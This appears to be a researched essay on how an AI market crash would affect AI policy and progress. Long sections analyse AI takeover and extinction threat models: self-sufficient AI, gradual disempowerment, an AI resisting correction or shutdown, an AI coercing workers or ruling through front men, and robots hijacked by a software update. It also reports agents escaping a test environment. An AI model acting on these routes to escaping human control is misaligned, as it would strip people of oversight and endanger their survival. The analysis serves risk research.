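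Investors have bet on futures that cannot all happen. Some are paying for huge data centres in places such as the United Arab Emirates to run AI for the rest of the world, while others are paying for every country to have its own data centres. Likewise, either the companies that develop AI models will keep most of the profits, or the companies that build products on them will. As it becomes clearer which future is coming, investors who backed the alternatives will sell, even if AI as a whole is thriving.

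AI companies also need unusual help from governments, which approve data centres and power plants, influence how copyright law applies to training, and buy AI themselves. If AI becomes less popular in Washington, officials have less reason to help. Investors then see more risk and sell, which makes officials more doubtful still. Finally, AI looks like a bubble. Technology companies make up a growing part of the stock market, and many of their shareholders do not believe strongly in AI. Talk of a crash may prompt them to sell while they still have a profit.

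Leicht thinks the largest developers would keep making progress anyway. They depend less than other companies on any one version of the future, many of their researchers are there for more than money, and most of the computing they need for the next few years is already paid for or promised. Policy is more fragile, and Leicht expects four kinds of damage:

- Experts who stressed the most dramatic forecasts would lose credibility, because policymakers keep their old memos and would compare them with events.
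- Governments would find it harder to defend favours to the AI industry. Environmentalists, trade unions and copyright holders would all feel vindicated.
- Laws against catastrophic risks would lose support. They already lack a political home, since the right tends to dislike regulation and the left tends to doubt that AI is advancing so fast.
- Populist politicians could dismiss serious claims about AI and push through crude restrictions.

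Leicht thinks it is too late for experts to protect themselves by explaining that they never ruled out a crash, because the public never noticed the fine distinctions between their forecasts and sceptics would treat any clarification as a retreat. Leicht's advice is to "do nothing", meaning that anyone whose arguments relied on rapid progress and rising investment should keep quiet during a crash and return when interest in AI revives.

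This advice may protect an individual's reputation, but it seems harmful if everyone follows it. Ellen expects a crash to create a brief opportunity for restrictions, and the people who know most about catastrophic risk would be silent during it. Laws written then would reflect other concerns. The advice also works only if attention returns before dangerous AI arrives. If Leicht is right that a crash would barely slow AI down, there may not be much time to wait.

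Leicht and Ellen both think a crash would strengthen the AI industry's opponents, but Leicht sees the resulting laws as a threat to sensible policy, while Ellen wants many of them. Leicht also admits that investors might move their money to other AI companies. A small crash could help by teaching policymakers to judge AI by something other than its latest products, since some of the most serious risks come from models that companies use internally before the public sees them.

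### The midterm elections and the sell-off

Leicht's predictions have had a partial test. On 3 November 2026, American voters gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress, and many of the winners had campaigned against the AI industry. But the Nasdaq had reached a record in October and much of its fall came after the vote, so the election is evidence of what voters thought near the top of the market, not of how they would react to a long slump.

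Political concern about AI can grow without a crash. In November 2025, Weigel's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* described anger in both parties and cited a poll in which only 17% of Americans wanted more use of AI in everyday life. The following June, Birnbaum and Allison's *Data centres to deepfakes* found resentment deepening during a stock market rally driven by AI. Voters blamed AI for higher electricity bills and feared for their jobs. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The same article links the growing concern to a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Cyberattacks and higher electricity bills would still bother voters if Nvidia's shares fell.

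If anything, the election may have helped push shares down. PYMNTS's *Democratic Sweep Could Slow AI Build Out* warned that the result could discourage data centre construction in several states. That fits Leicht's account of how politics and investment affect each other, but here the political backlash came before the heaviest selling.

The results for candidates are harder to interpret. Public First, a campaign group that supports stricter regulation and receives money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Its rival, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million on candidates it expected to favour light regulation, and 41 of its 48 won. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed many people in safe seats. Some of its candidates also don't share its views. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main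 beneficiaries, called for federal safeguards and said he worried that AI could "destroy our kids".

AI was not the main issue for most voters either. A Republican consultant quoted in *Big Tech goes down with GOP* (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues) put the war in Iran and its effects at home among the top concerns. Polls described in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) found the public wary of AI but unlikely to rank it high when deciding how to vote. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, but *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Cato Institute, 2026) notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules.

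Still, Leicht's fear that populists would dismiss warnings of catastrophe has not come true so far. He had expected the left to reject such warnings because they came from Silicon Valley. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia instead used them as a reason to distrust the industry, attacking technology billionaires for building bunkers while warning that their own AI "risks human extinction". One speech is weak evidence against Leicht's prediction, but the new members of the House include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado. Their terms run until January 2029, even if the market crashes.

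A crash would also give Congress new reasons to act. On 29 October, progressives in the House introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the bubble bursts. Greg Casar, who leads the progressive caucus, wants the new majority to protect "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Bailouts, jobs and electricity bills are likely to remain popular causes in a slump, and acting on them could make AI development more expensive. But these causes would not by themselves lead to laws requiring developers to test whether a model can escape control. Local limits on data centres can also move computing elsewhere, and Google has just announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

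Any federal law would need 60 votes in the Senate and would have to avoid a presidential veto, so a minority could block it. Safety campaigners will need votes from both parties, and a loss of credibility could hurt them most when they seek those votes. A senator who is already angry about data centres may vote for restrictions without believing in powerful AI, but one who likes the industry and worries about catastrophe needs that belief, and a long slump would give that senator an excuse to stop worrying.

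## The case that automated industry could end human survival

AI still depends on human workers, but robots might one day end that dependence by automating ordinary industry. Whether a senator who likes the AI industry should still worry about extinction depends partly on whether this happens.

The argument that this might end in extinction has four premises:

1. AI and robots come to do all the work needed to maintain and expand themselves.
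2. People then lose the protection that comes from being needed.
3. The AI systems, or the people who direct them, pursue aims that conflict with human survival.
4. People can no longer stop them.

The conclusion follows only if all four claims are true. The first two alone would not lead to anyone's death, since a country could leave its work to machines and divide the proceeds. An AI with dangerous aims might still fail to achieve them if people could switch it off.

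Public estimates of the danger are often vague about which outcome they cover. In September 2026 researchers at Anthropic acknowledged some chance that AI will kill off humanity within a decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected guesses at "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy put it at 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considered doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people who give such figures mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, calls all these estimates wild guesses.

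Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from two other permanent outcomes. In an irreversible collapse, some people may survive, but they can never rebuild a civilisation with a future. In permanent disempowerment, people may even be prosperous, but they have lost their influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it.

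Collapse and disempowerment need much less automation than extinction does. An AI could control a government while people still ran the power stations, as long as they followed its orders. It could also help cause a collapse even if it couldn't survive one. Extinction is harder to cause because people live in so many places and conditions. Evidence that AI could cause a worldwide disaster therefore doesn't show that nobody would survive it, and Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence for every step in between.

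### Why an AI would need to be self-sufficient first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, has compared losing a conflict with a very capable AI to everybody on Earth falling over dead in the same second. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an AI that did this in a society like today's would probably doom itself too.

Power plants need human staff and replacements for parts that break. The chips that run AI last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains, which spans several continents and has only a few important companies at each stage. Engineers learn much of the work by apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

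A very capable AI might work out how to do all the jobs itself. But it could not be sure without practising, and people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals. Robots with hands as good as a person's would help, but making chips also takes skills that most people lack. The AI might also try to coerce or persuade the workers it needed until it had learned their skills. It would then have to get nearly all of them to cooperate, in many countries, which is harder than persuading a few chosen people.

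All of this assumes that the AI has long-term goals and must survive to pursue them. An AI without such goals might not try to avoid destroying itself, but it would also have less reason to seize power. The post acknowledges that machines could commit murder-suicide, as some humans do.

One reader fairly objected that the post never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so overlooks partial solutions. An AI would need only enough electricity and spare chips to run a much smaller system until robots could make more chips. It would not have to replace the whole chip industry on the first day. The five to seven years are then a deadline, and whether an AI could meet it depends on how fast robots can multiply.

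An AI could therefore survive human extinction only if its machines could run without people, and a far-sighted AI would have reason to cause extinction only in that case. A reckless system, or people using AI as a weapon, might kill everyone even if the machines would then run down. An essay on LessWrong, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, adds that an AI could also rule the world without robots by enslaving people.

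### The sudden route

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, which a very advanced AI causes abruptly, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms weaken institutions until some shock makes them collapse permanently. A takeover by an AI that no longer needs people would be decisive.

Older versions of this story often relied on nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves and build things atom by atom. An AI's nanomachines could multiply in secret within days or weeks, work without people, and strike everywhere before anyone could retaliate. But many readers find both nanotechnology and vastly superhuman intelligence improbable, and a story that requires both is less likely than either one alone.

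In the LessWrong essay's scenario, an AI first gains power in one country, ruling through human front men. It then builds a large economy there in which robots make more robots. Finally, it attacks the rest of the world with weapons that already exist or that people could develop.

The second step is the weak one. The robotic economy would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, and chip factories would be especially hard to build. Until that economy was complete, the AI would depend on a few data centres that other countries could bomb or cut off from power. The essay concedes that hiding construction on that scale would be difficult, and the time needed to build it would give rival AI systems a chance to take over other countries. The essay offers no calculation to support its guess that the work might take about a year.

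However, an AI would have nothing to hide if companies openly built the robots for profit. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a single software update could put millions of robots under an enemy's control. They work at RAND, an American research organisation known for its studies of nuclear strategy. They worry most about robots that can move around freely, handle objects skilfully and run powerful AI on board. The enemy in their examples is usually a hostile state or a criminal group, but they also consider an AI that escapes control.

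Their worst cases are attacks on infrastructure, which fall far short of extinction. But they mention that after such an attack, a country might be short of trained people to make repairs, because robots had been doing those jobs. This bears directly on the first premise, since the automation that lets AI operate with less human help also leaves people more dependent on AI.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. To do that, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting attempts to shut them down. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July did some of this on a small scale.

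### The gradual route

People could also lose their place in the economy without any attack. They would lose wages first, then political influence, and finally the resources they need to live.

Workers cannot charge much more for a job than it costs to have a machine do it equally well. Suppose a robot able to do a builder's work costs $5 a day to own and run. Builders could then earn only about $5 a day, even in a city where food alone costs $10. Earlier machines left people plenty of other work because there were always tasks the machines could not do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI able to do virtually any mental task might leave people with no advantage worth a living wage. With capable robots, the same would be true of physical work.

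People might then lose political influence too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the best-known account, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who call the process gradual disempowerment. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. As AI replaces workers, officials and writers, those institutions could serve human interests less and less, and at some point people would be unable to reverse the change.

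*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that gets its income from oil has less reason to look after its citizens than one that taxes their wages, and the same could be true of a government that taxed AI. The paper overstates the comparison when it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent much of their oil money on public jobs and subsidies for citizens who have little say in politics, which suggests that people can lose political influence and still be provided for. But those governments still need human soldiers, police and civil servants, which a fully automated state would not.

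People could lose some of their influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that workers will compete first against teams of people and AI, and later against AI alone. If people in those teams let the AI make the important choices, and the teams win because they cost less, important work could stop reflecting human values while people are still paid to do it.

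The process would be lethal because people would lose access to resources. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes an economy in which companies that run themselves have replaced human institutions and do most of the trading and consuming. Most people would then have nothing to trade for the land, energy and food that humans need to survive. No person or company would have decided to create this economy, so nobody would be responsible for making it safe.

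#### Are unemployment and extinction the same problem?

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, writes that the usual argument for extinction is that people will build AI that does everything better than they do, let it act independently, and fail to give it the right goals. Such an AI could pursue its goals by killing everybody, but that would be unprecedented. The familiar ways are to earn money, invest it, form alliances, persuade people and influence governments. An AI that outdid people at every job would probably outdo them at these too. In her view, unemployment would be the visible part of a general loss of power, and the AI's aims might win out "in a trillion small familiar ways".

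Total unemployment does not by itself kill anyone. Children and pensioners live without wages because somebody with resources cares about them or the law provides for them. Even if a single tyrant owned every machine on Earth and let everyone else starve, the tyrant's own family would still be fed. That would be among the worst crimes imaginable, but it would not be extinction. Everyone would die only if the people in charge wanted that or the machines stopped serving any human being.

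Grace accepts most of this. People could lose their jobs and still survive if AI cared about them in the right way, and a very capable AI that attacked early could kill everyone before they lost their jobs. Unemployment and extinction are the same problem only if AI systems have aims of their own that leave people out. The argument for the gradual route therefore depends mostly on premise 3, and evidence that robots will take every job does little to support that premise.

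*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, gives another reason for doubt, which is that people will still be able to elect representatives, regulate AI and redistribute its profits to those who lose their jobs. Grace would answer that people who cannot compete with AI for work are unlikely to do well against it in political strategy either. Elections also depend on soldiers and officials to carry out the result, and if machines held those posts, an election would matter only as long as they obeyed the winner.

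Jedlička objects that both Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts contain only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards disaster and hardly anyone fights back. Historically, people have reacted to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, as when a rumour that a bank will fail makes customers withdraw their money, which ruins the bank. Fear of AI could start strikes, bans and mass movements long before AI could run the economy, and the gradual process might then stop, reverse or turn into open conflict. The votes against data centres in 43 American cities are a mild early example.

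This weakens any forecast that the gradual route must end in disempowerment, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Success probably depends on timing, because a general strike would lose almost all its power once the economy no longer needed workers.

### When a fully automated economy leaves people with nothing

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, turn the argument into a formal model. In it, production needs hardware, which does the physical work, and software, which tells the hardware what to do. People's thinking counts as part of the software. If machines can do all of that thinking, total output is

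Y = F(αK, A(hN + ψχK))

Here K is the stock of machines, including robots and computers, and N is the number of people. hN is the thinking people supply, where h is their average skill, and ψχK is the thinking computers supply, which depends on how many computers there are and how efficient their algorithms are. A is the general level of technology, and α measures how productive the hardware is.

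The formula adds human and machine thinking together, so either can replace the other. Suppose people and computers start by supplying 100 units each. If computing then grows a thousandfold while the population stays the same, people supply 100 units out of 100,100, or about 0.1%. Output becomes roughly proportional to the number of machines, and it would hardly change if everybody stopped working.

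The result is very different if even a few essential tasks still need people. The shortage of human labor then limits what machines can produce, as having only one waiter limits a restaurant with fifty cooks, and growth continues to depend on making people more productive. Partial automation therefore leaves people with considerable bargaining power. On this model, premise 2 follows only if premise 1 is true almost without exception.

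A second equation shows where the output goes:

Change in K = Y − C − δK

C is what people consume and δK is the wear on existing machines. Whatever is left becomes new machines. Now suppose that an AI controls the whole economy and aims to produce as much as possible of something people don't need, such as paperclips, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example. Every unit of output that people consume could have gone into paperclips or machines. If people starved, production would stop in today's economy but would not fall in this one, so the AI would produce the most by setting C to zero.

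People therefore end up with nothing when their work adds nothing to output, an AI decides how to divide that output, and the AI's goal gives no weight to something they need to live. The AI does not have to hate them for this to happen.

The last condition covers several cases. An AI might value most of what people consume but leave out one necessity, such as fresh water or a survivable temperature, and stop providing it as soon as the AI learned how to supply the rest without it. It might also value something that turns out to be lethal. Or an AI with good goals might fail to notice the side effects of very rapid growth and then resist correction, so that the danger rises year after year. Growiec and Prettner include psychological harm from an alien, machine-run world among those side effects.

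The danger depends heavily on the AI giving human welfare exactly zero weight. If it devoted 1% of consumption to people, and the economy grew to a hundred times its present size, people would have about as much in total as they have now. But that 1% would have to include everything they need, and no one yet knows how to guarantee that a system powerful enough to run the world would care about people even that much.

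Growiec and Prettner also take robots for granted in their equations, leaving out human physical labour and assuming that energy will not run short. Their model therefore cannot be used to predict whether machines will be able to run a copper mine, only what follows if they can.

#### From control of the economy to a probability

Growiec and Prettner think full automation would require an AI takeover, because human managers, generals and politicians would slow everything down. Each company or country would have a reason to hand over decisions before its rivals did. This argument is plausible for an economy growing as fast as it can. A society could choose to grow more slowly and keep people in charge, but Growiec and Prettner doubt the choice would last while others could gain by abandoning it.

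They then break the probability of doom into four parts: the probability that AI able to do all work arrives within a chosen period (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that its goals are right at first but it cannot be corrected when they go wrong later (p₄).

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The authors made up the following values to show how people reach such different totals:

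| Outlook | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No idea about anything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% |
| AI certain, takeover unlikely | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Takeover likely, but AI probably benign | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% |
| Every step unlikely | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% |

People with the first three outlooks would give nearly the same total but disagree about almost all the estimates used to reach it. In the first row, even if the AI started with perfect goals (p₃ = 0), the total would fall only to 12.5%, because the AI could still go wrong later. The totals include the risk of permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, since "doom" here covers both.

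The model also suggests why the promise of enormous wealth might not justify much risk. Growiec and Prettner assume, as economists usually do, that extra consumption matters less the more people already have. In one version, wellbeing is 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption in multiples of what a person needs to survive. Someone with ten times that amount has a wellbeing of 0.9, which unlimited wealth could raise only to 1. In a single gamble between unlimited wealth and death, that person should refuse any risk of death above 10%. Other versions, in which wellbeing has no upper limit, allow a larger risk.

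### Could AI actually kill everyone?

Before the paper on robots, Vermeer led a RAND project that examined whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. A catastrophe with survivors did not count as extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer says the three-person team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered.

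The researchers examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. They concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI somehow launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. The explosions would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few weapons to poison all farmland.

The RAND team was more worried about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could perhaps come closer to killing everyone, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), citing the full study, reports that the team could not say whether this was a likely extinction risk and would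 not rule it out.

Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, such as those near the poles. But certain industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat that might disprove its hypothesis, but could not see clearly what part AI would play.

In every case, an AI would need four things:

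- the aim of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

If it lacked any one of them, it would fail. The last matters because killing the final survivors would take further work after society had collapsed, when the infrastructure that AI relies on today would almost certainly have shut down. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely difficult to cause and could not happen by accident in these scenarios, though it is not absurd to think that AI could manage it one day. Vermeer opposes halting AI development over such an uncertain danger, because people value the benefits, and recommends safety research, fewer nuclear weapons and better monitoring for pandemics.

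This is the best evidence against a quick extinction by present-day means. RAND's objection is strong in 2026, but it would weaken with each step towards full automation. Self-sufficient AI would have the fourth ability by definition. Robots would also give it much of the second, and it would need less of the third because it would have fewer people to persuade. It would still have to meet the first requirement, the aim of killing everyone.

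Growiec and Prettner's model also casts doubt on RAND's statement that extinction must be intended. In the model, AI kills people by taking the resources people need, without having their deaths as a goal. People have driven many species to extinction in a similar way, by turning forests into farms. RAND's statement applies to the three scenarios its researchers studied, none of which involved an expanding industry that used up the land, water and energy people live on. Such an expansion would be slower and more visible than a pandemic, so the argument again depends on whether people could stop it.

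The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about such dangers, makes a different criticism of the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It asks why an AI much cleverer than the researchers would keep to the three methods they thought of. It also argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

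One reader replied that this changes the question from extinction, which RAND had asked about, to control. The criticism is partly right. Rotterdam shows that a country can lose control after relatively few deaths, but nearly all of the Dutch survived the occupation, and the occupiers wanted their labour. The example is relevant to extinction only if the new ruler has no use for people, and that again requires self-sufficient AI. The Observatory's argument about time is stronger. RAND's isolated communities, which are safe from a pandemic that ends in a year or two, are much less safe from a ruler that can keep looking for them for a century.

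In the early stages, people could probably switch the machines off, because AI would still rely on power plants and data centres that people control. Sienicki and Sienicki note that handing work to AI does not in itself disempower people, as long as they keep the right to decide and have some way to replace the system. But they could lose the ability to replace it even if nobody took it away. After a few decades of automated farms and factories, few people might know how to run them, and shutting down a dangerous AI would also shut down the food supply.

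Growiec and Prettner describe the same danger in the opposite case, where a friendly AI one day stops working. People would have to rebuild by hand and from memory, perhaps amid widespread violence. Growiec and Prettner leave open whether humanity would survive.

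## How much a funding collapse would slow AI

The delay in the survival formula, T, could be much shorter than the winter, because investors pay for only part of what makes AI advance and the data centres they have already paid for would keep running after new funding stopped.

### The inputs to progress

Developers make AI more capable largely by using more effective compute, or computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result with a third of the computing power, adopting it has the same effect as tripling the developer's hardware. Effective compute grows when developers spend more on computing, when chips deliver more computing per dollar, and when researchers find better algorithms.

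These growth rates multiply. As an illustration, suppose that spending grows 2.5-fold a year, computing per dollar 1.4-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Effective compute then grows 2.5 × 1.4 × 3 = 10.5 times a year. Now suppose that a winter holds spending flat and slows algorithms to a doubling each year, while chips improve as before. Growth falls to 1 × 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 times a year. Four years of progress at the old pace would then take

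4 × ln 10.5 ÷ ln 2.8 ≈ 9.1 years.

A winter that lasted those nine years would have delayed AI by about five.

Measured growth is close to these figures. Computing at the leading AI companies has grown three- to fourfold a year, according to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. That growth comes from both higher spending and better chips, which have a combined factor of 3.5 in the example. The same article puts the improvement in algorithms at more than threefold a year. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found in 2022 that chip performance per dollar had doubled about every 2.1 years, which is about 1.4-fold growth a year.

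Growth in spending is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's computing bill rose from roughly $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, a factor of 2.2. The four big American technology companies raised their capital spending by 84% in the year to autumn 2026. With a yearly spending growth factor of 2.2 instead of 2.5, the four years of progress would take 8.6 years in a winter, and with 1.84 they would take 7.9.

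A single cut would slow AI less than a long stretch without growth. If developers lost 90% of their computing budgets overnight, and the budgets then resumed growing 2.5-fold a year, AI would be only about a year behind schedule, because effective compute normally grows about tenfold a year. Halving the budgets would delay it by less than four months. These estimates are based on the convenient assumption that each tenfold increase in effective compute brings a similar gain in ability, which may be wrong for the abilities that matter most.

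### Who pays for each input

Spending on computing depends most directly on investors, though less than it used to. 80,000 Hours reports that the leading companies' revenues have grown four to five times a year, a little faster than their computing. A company whose revenue keeps growing at that rate could eventually pay for its own research, but Anthropic still needs investors to pay for new models.

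Chips improved for decades without much help from AI investors, but that has changed. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip grew a million-fold. Buyers of personal computers and phones paid for most of that investment. In Nvidia's latest quarter, data centres brought in 93% of revenue. An AI winter today would therefore also reduce funding for chip research, which neither of the earlier winters did much, and 1.4 may be too high for a long winter.

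Better algorithms come from researchers and experiments. Epoch AI expects that when computing is scarcer, researchers will run fewer or smaller experiments and discover less. But scarcity can also push them to use computing more efficiently. The Chinese company DeepSeek, cut off from the best American chips, trained its V3 model in 2024 with far less computing than its American rivals used. Nobody has measured how fast algorithms improve when the whole field is short of money, so the slowdown from 3 to 2 in the example is a guess.

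### Computing already on order

In a discussion with Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a reader of an essay about AI shares predicted that a burst bubble would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. The reader's reason was that AI progress depends on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field. Other technologies are less sensitive to funding. Apple, for example, held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so a shortage of money would hardly have hurt the iPhone.

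Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot. But much of the coming growth in computing will come from investment already made, so cuts might take effect only after a couple of years, and by then new advances might have brought investors back. The reader had worried that lower investment would lead to weaker AI, which would reduce investment further, but came away thinking this spiral less likely. Todd had also argued that share prices could crash without investment falling much, but conceded that this has become less plausible as companies borrow more to build.

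Companies' total computing could keep growing even after a deep cut in spending. If they have been buying 3.5 times as much computing each year as the year before, this year's purchases make up about 71% of everything they own. If they spend the same amount next year, better chips give them 1.4 times as much computing as they bought this year, and the total doubles. If they cut spending by half, the total still grows by 50%, and after a 90% cut it grows by 10%. Worn-out chips make little difference at first, because those bought five years ago are less than 1% of the stock.

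Long construction times add to the lag. Epoch AI estimates that a company can rent chips almost at once and buy them in about half a year, but that a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory four to five. Most of the data centres due to open in 2027 are already funded. Developers can try to cancel orders, but contracts like Anthropic's oblige them to pay for most of what they ordered.

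The lag also applies to the recovery. If investors return in 2032, the data centres they pay for will open in 2033 or 2034. So existing orders prevent a slowdown only if the winter is short. In a long winter, they postpone the slowdown without making it smaller.

### The winters of the 1970s and 1980s

Governments caused the first AI winter by cutting funding, since they paid for nearly all the research. In 1966 an American committee called ALPAC reported that computers translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people, and federal agencies largely stopped funding machine translation. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks could not compute some elementary functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is switched on. The proof applied only to single-layer networks (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, *A Brief History of AI*,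 2022), but it put funders off neural networks in general.

Britain then cut AI funding after James Lighthill reported that no part of the field had achieved "the major impact that was then promised". In the United States, DARPA had given AI laboratories large, loosely defined grants during the 1960s, but it now wanted timelines and a description of what each project would deliver. In 1974 it cancelled a speech recognition programme at Carnegie Mellon University that had been receiving about $3 million a year.

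Research continued on a smaller scale. At Stanford, MYCIN's developers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into about 600 rules. The resulting program diagnosed blood infections as well as the specialists did. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan published the neocognitron, an ancestor of the neural networks that recognise images today.

Expert systems such as MYCIN brought the funding back. One of these programs, R1, configured customers' computer orders and earned its owner $40 million in about four years, according to Toosi and colleagues. Japan's government committed more than $1.3 billion to a ten-year programme, and the United States and Britain responded with their own. By the late 1980s, AI was an industry worth billions of dollars.

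This time companies did much of the cutting. Many expert systems did not do what their sellers had promised, and customers stopped buying Lisp machines once cheaper general-purpose computers could run the same software. DARPA reduced its AI spending again in the late 1980s, and Japan's programme ended in 1992 well short of its goals. Researchers began calling their work "informatics" or "analytics" so that funders would not associate it with AI. Yet they also revived backpropagation in those years, and developers still use it to train networks with many layers. By the late 1990s neural networks from Bell Labs were reading a substantial share of American cheques.

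*NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) summarises the computer scientist James Hendler's account of the second AI winter. In Hendler's view, the American funding cuts of the 1970s took five to ten years to take effect because already approved projects ran to the end of their grants. This lag is longer than the roughly two years Todd suggests for data centres. It probably reflects how slowly a research field loses people, and it means that a winter could keep slowing progress in algorithms after computing had recovered.

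Nobody knows how much these winters delayed AI, but it may have been only a few years. Neural networks became really useful around 2012, when researchers had large collections of data from the internet and cheap, powerful chips that Nvidia had designed for video games. Neither existed in 1990, and more generous grants for AI would not have produced them much sooner. Computing kept getting cheaper throughout both winters because customers outside AI were paying for it. The two winters are therefore a poor guide to a future one, in which the main customers for advanced chips would be running out of money.

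### The dot-com crash and cheap computing

The Nasdaq lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. During the boom, telecommunications companies had borrowed heavily to lay far more fibre-optic cable than anyone yet needed, and two of the largest, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002. But new owners bought the cable for a fraction of what it had cost, the price of sending data collapsed, and companies such as YouTube could later afford to offer video for free. The number of people using the internet more than doubled between 2000 and 2005.

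Something similar could happen to data centres. 80,000 Hours puts the cost of using an AI chip at about $2 an hour, most of which pays for the chip itself. If a bankrupt company's chips each draw 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the power for each chip costs about 11 cents an hour. A buyer who got the chips for almost nothing could rent them out at 20 cents an hour and cover the electricity, with a little left for staff and repairs. At that price, a research group that had lost 90% of its budget could afford as much computing as before.

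Not everyone could do so at once, because a crash creates no new chips. It only moves existing ones to people who could not previously afford them, such as university researchers and companies with other sources of income. The low prices would also end sooner than they did after 2002. Fibre-optic cable works for decades, but AI chips last about five to seven years, and after three or four years newer chips would do the same work with much less electricity. The buildings and their power connections would last longer, so it would be quicker to start again when funding returned.

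### Why spending may slow without a winter

Even if investors stay enthusiastic, they cannot keep increasing spending at the recent rate for much longer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, made this argument in a debate quoted in *What happens if we have another AI winter*. The largest training run of 2020 cost perhaps $3 million to $5 million, and over the next five years the cost rose about 300-fold. Another rise of that size would bring the cost of a single run to $500 billion in 2030, which Kokotajlo thinks technology companies will not be able to afford. If AI has not radically automated the economy by then, progress should at least taper off, and AI that can do nearly everything people can might take much longer to arrive.

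Companies have more money than this argument suggests, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact limit. The big four alone plan to spend up to $740 billion this year, though that covers everything they build, not just one training run. The cost of the largest training runs has been rising about 3.2-fold a year, so if the largest run cost $500 billion in 2030, the largest would cost $1.6 trillion in 2031 and $5 trillion in 2032. If Kokotajlo has underestimated what companies can pay by a factor of ten, they would reach the limit only two years later.

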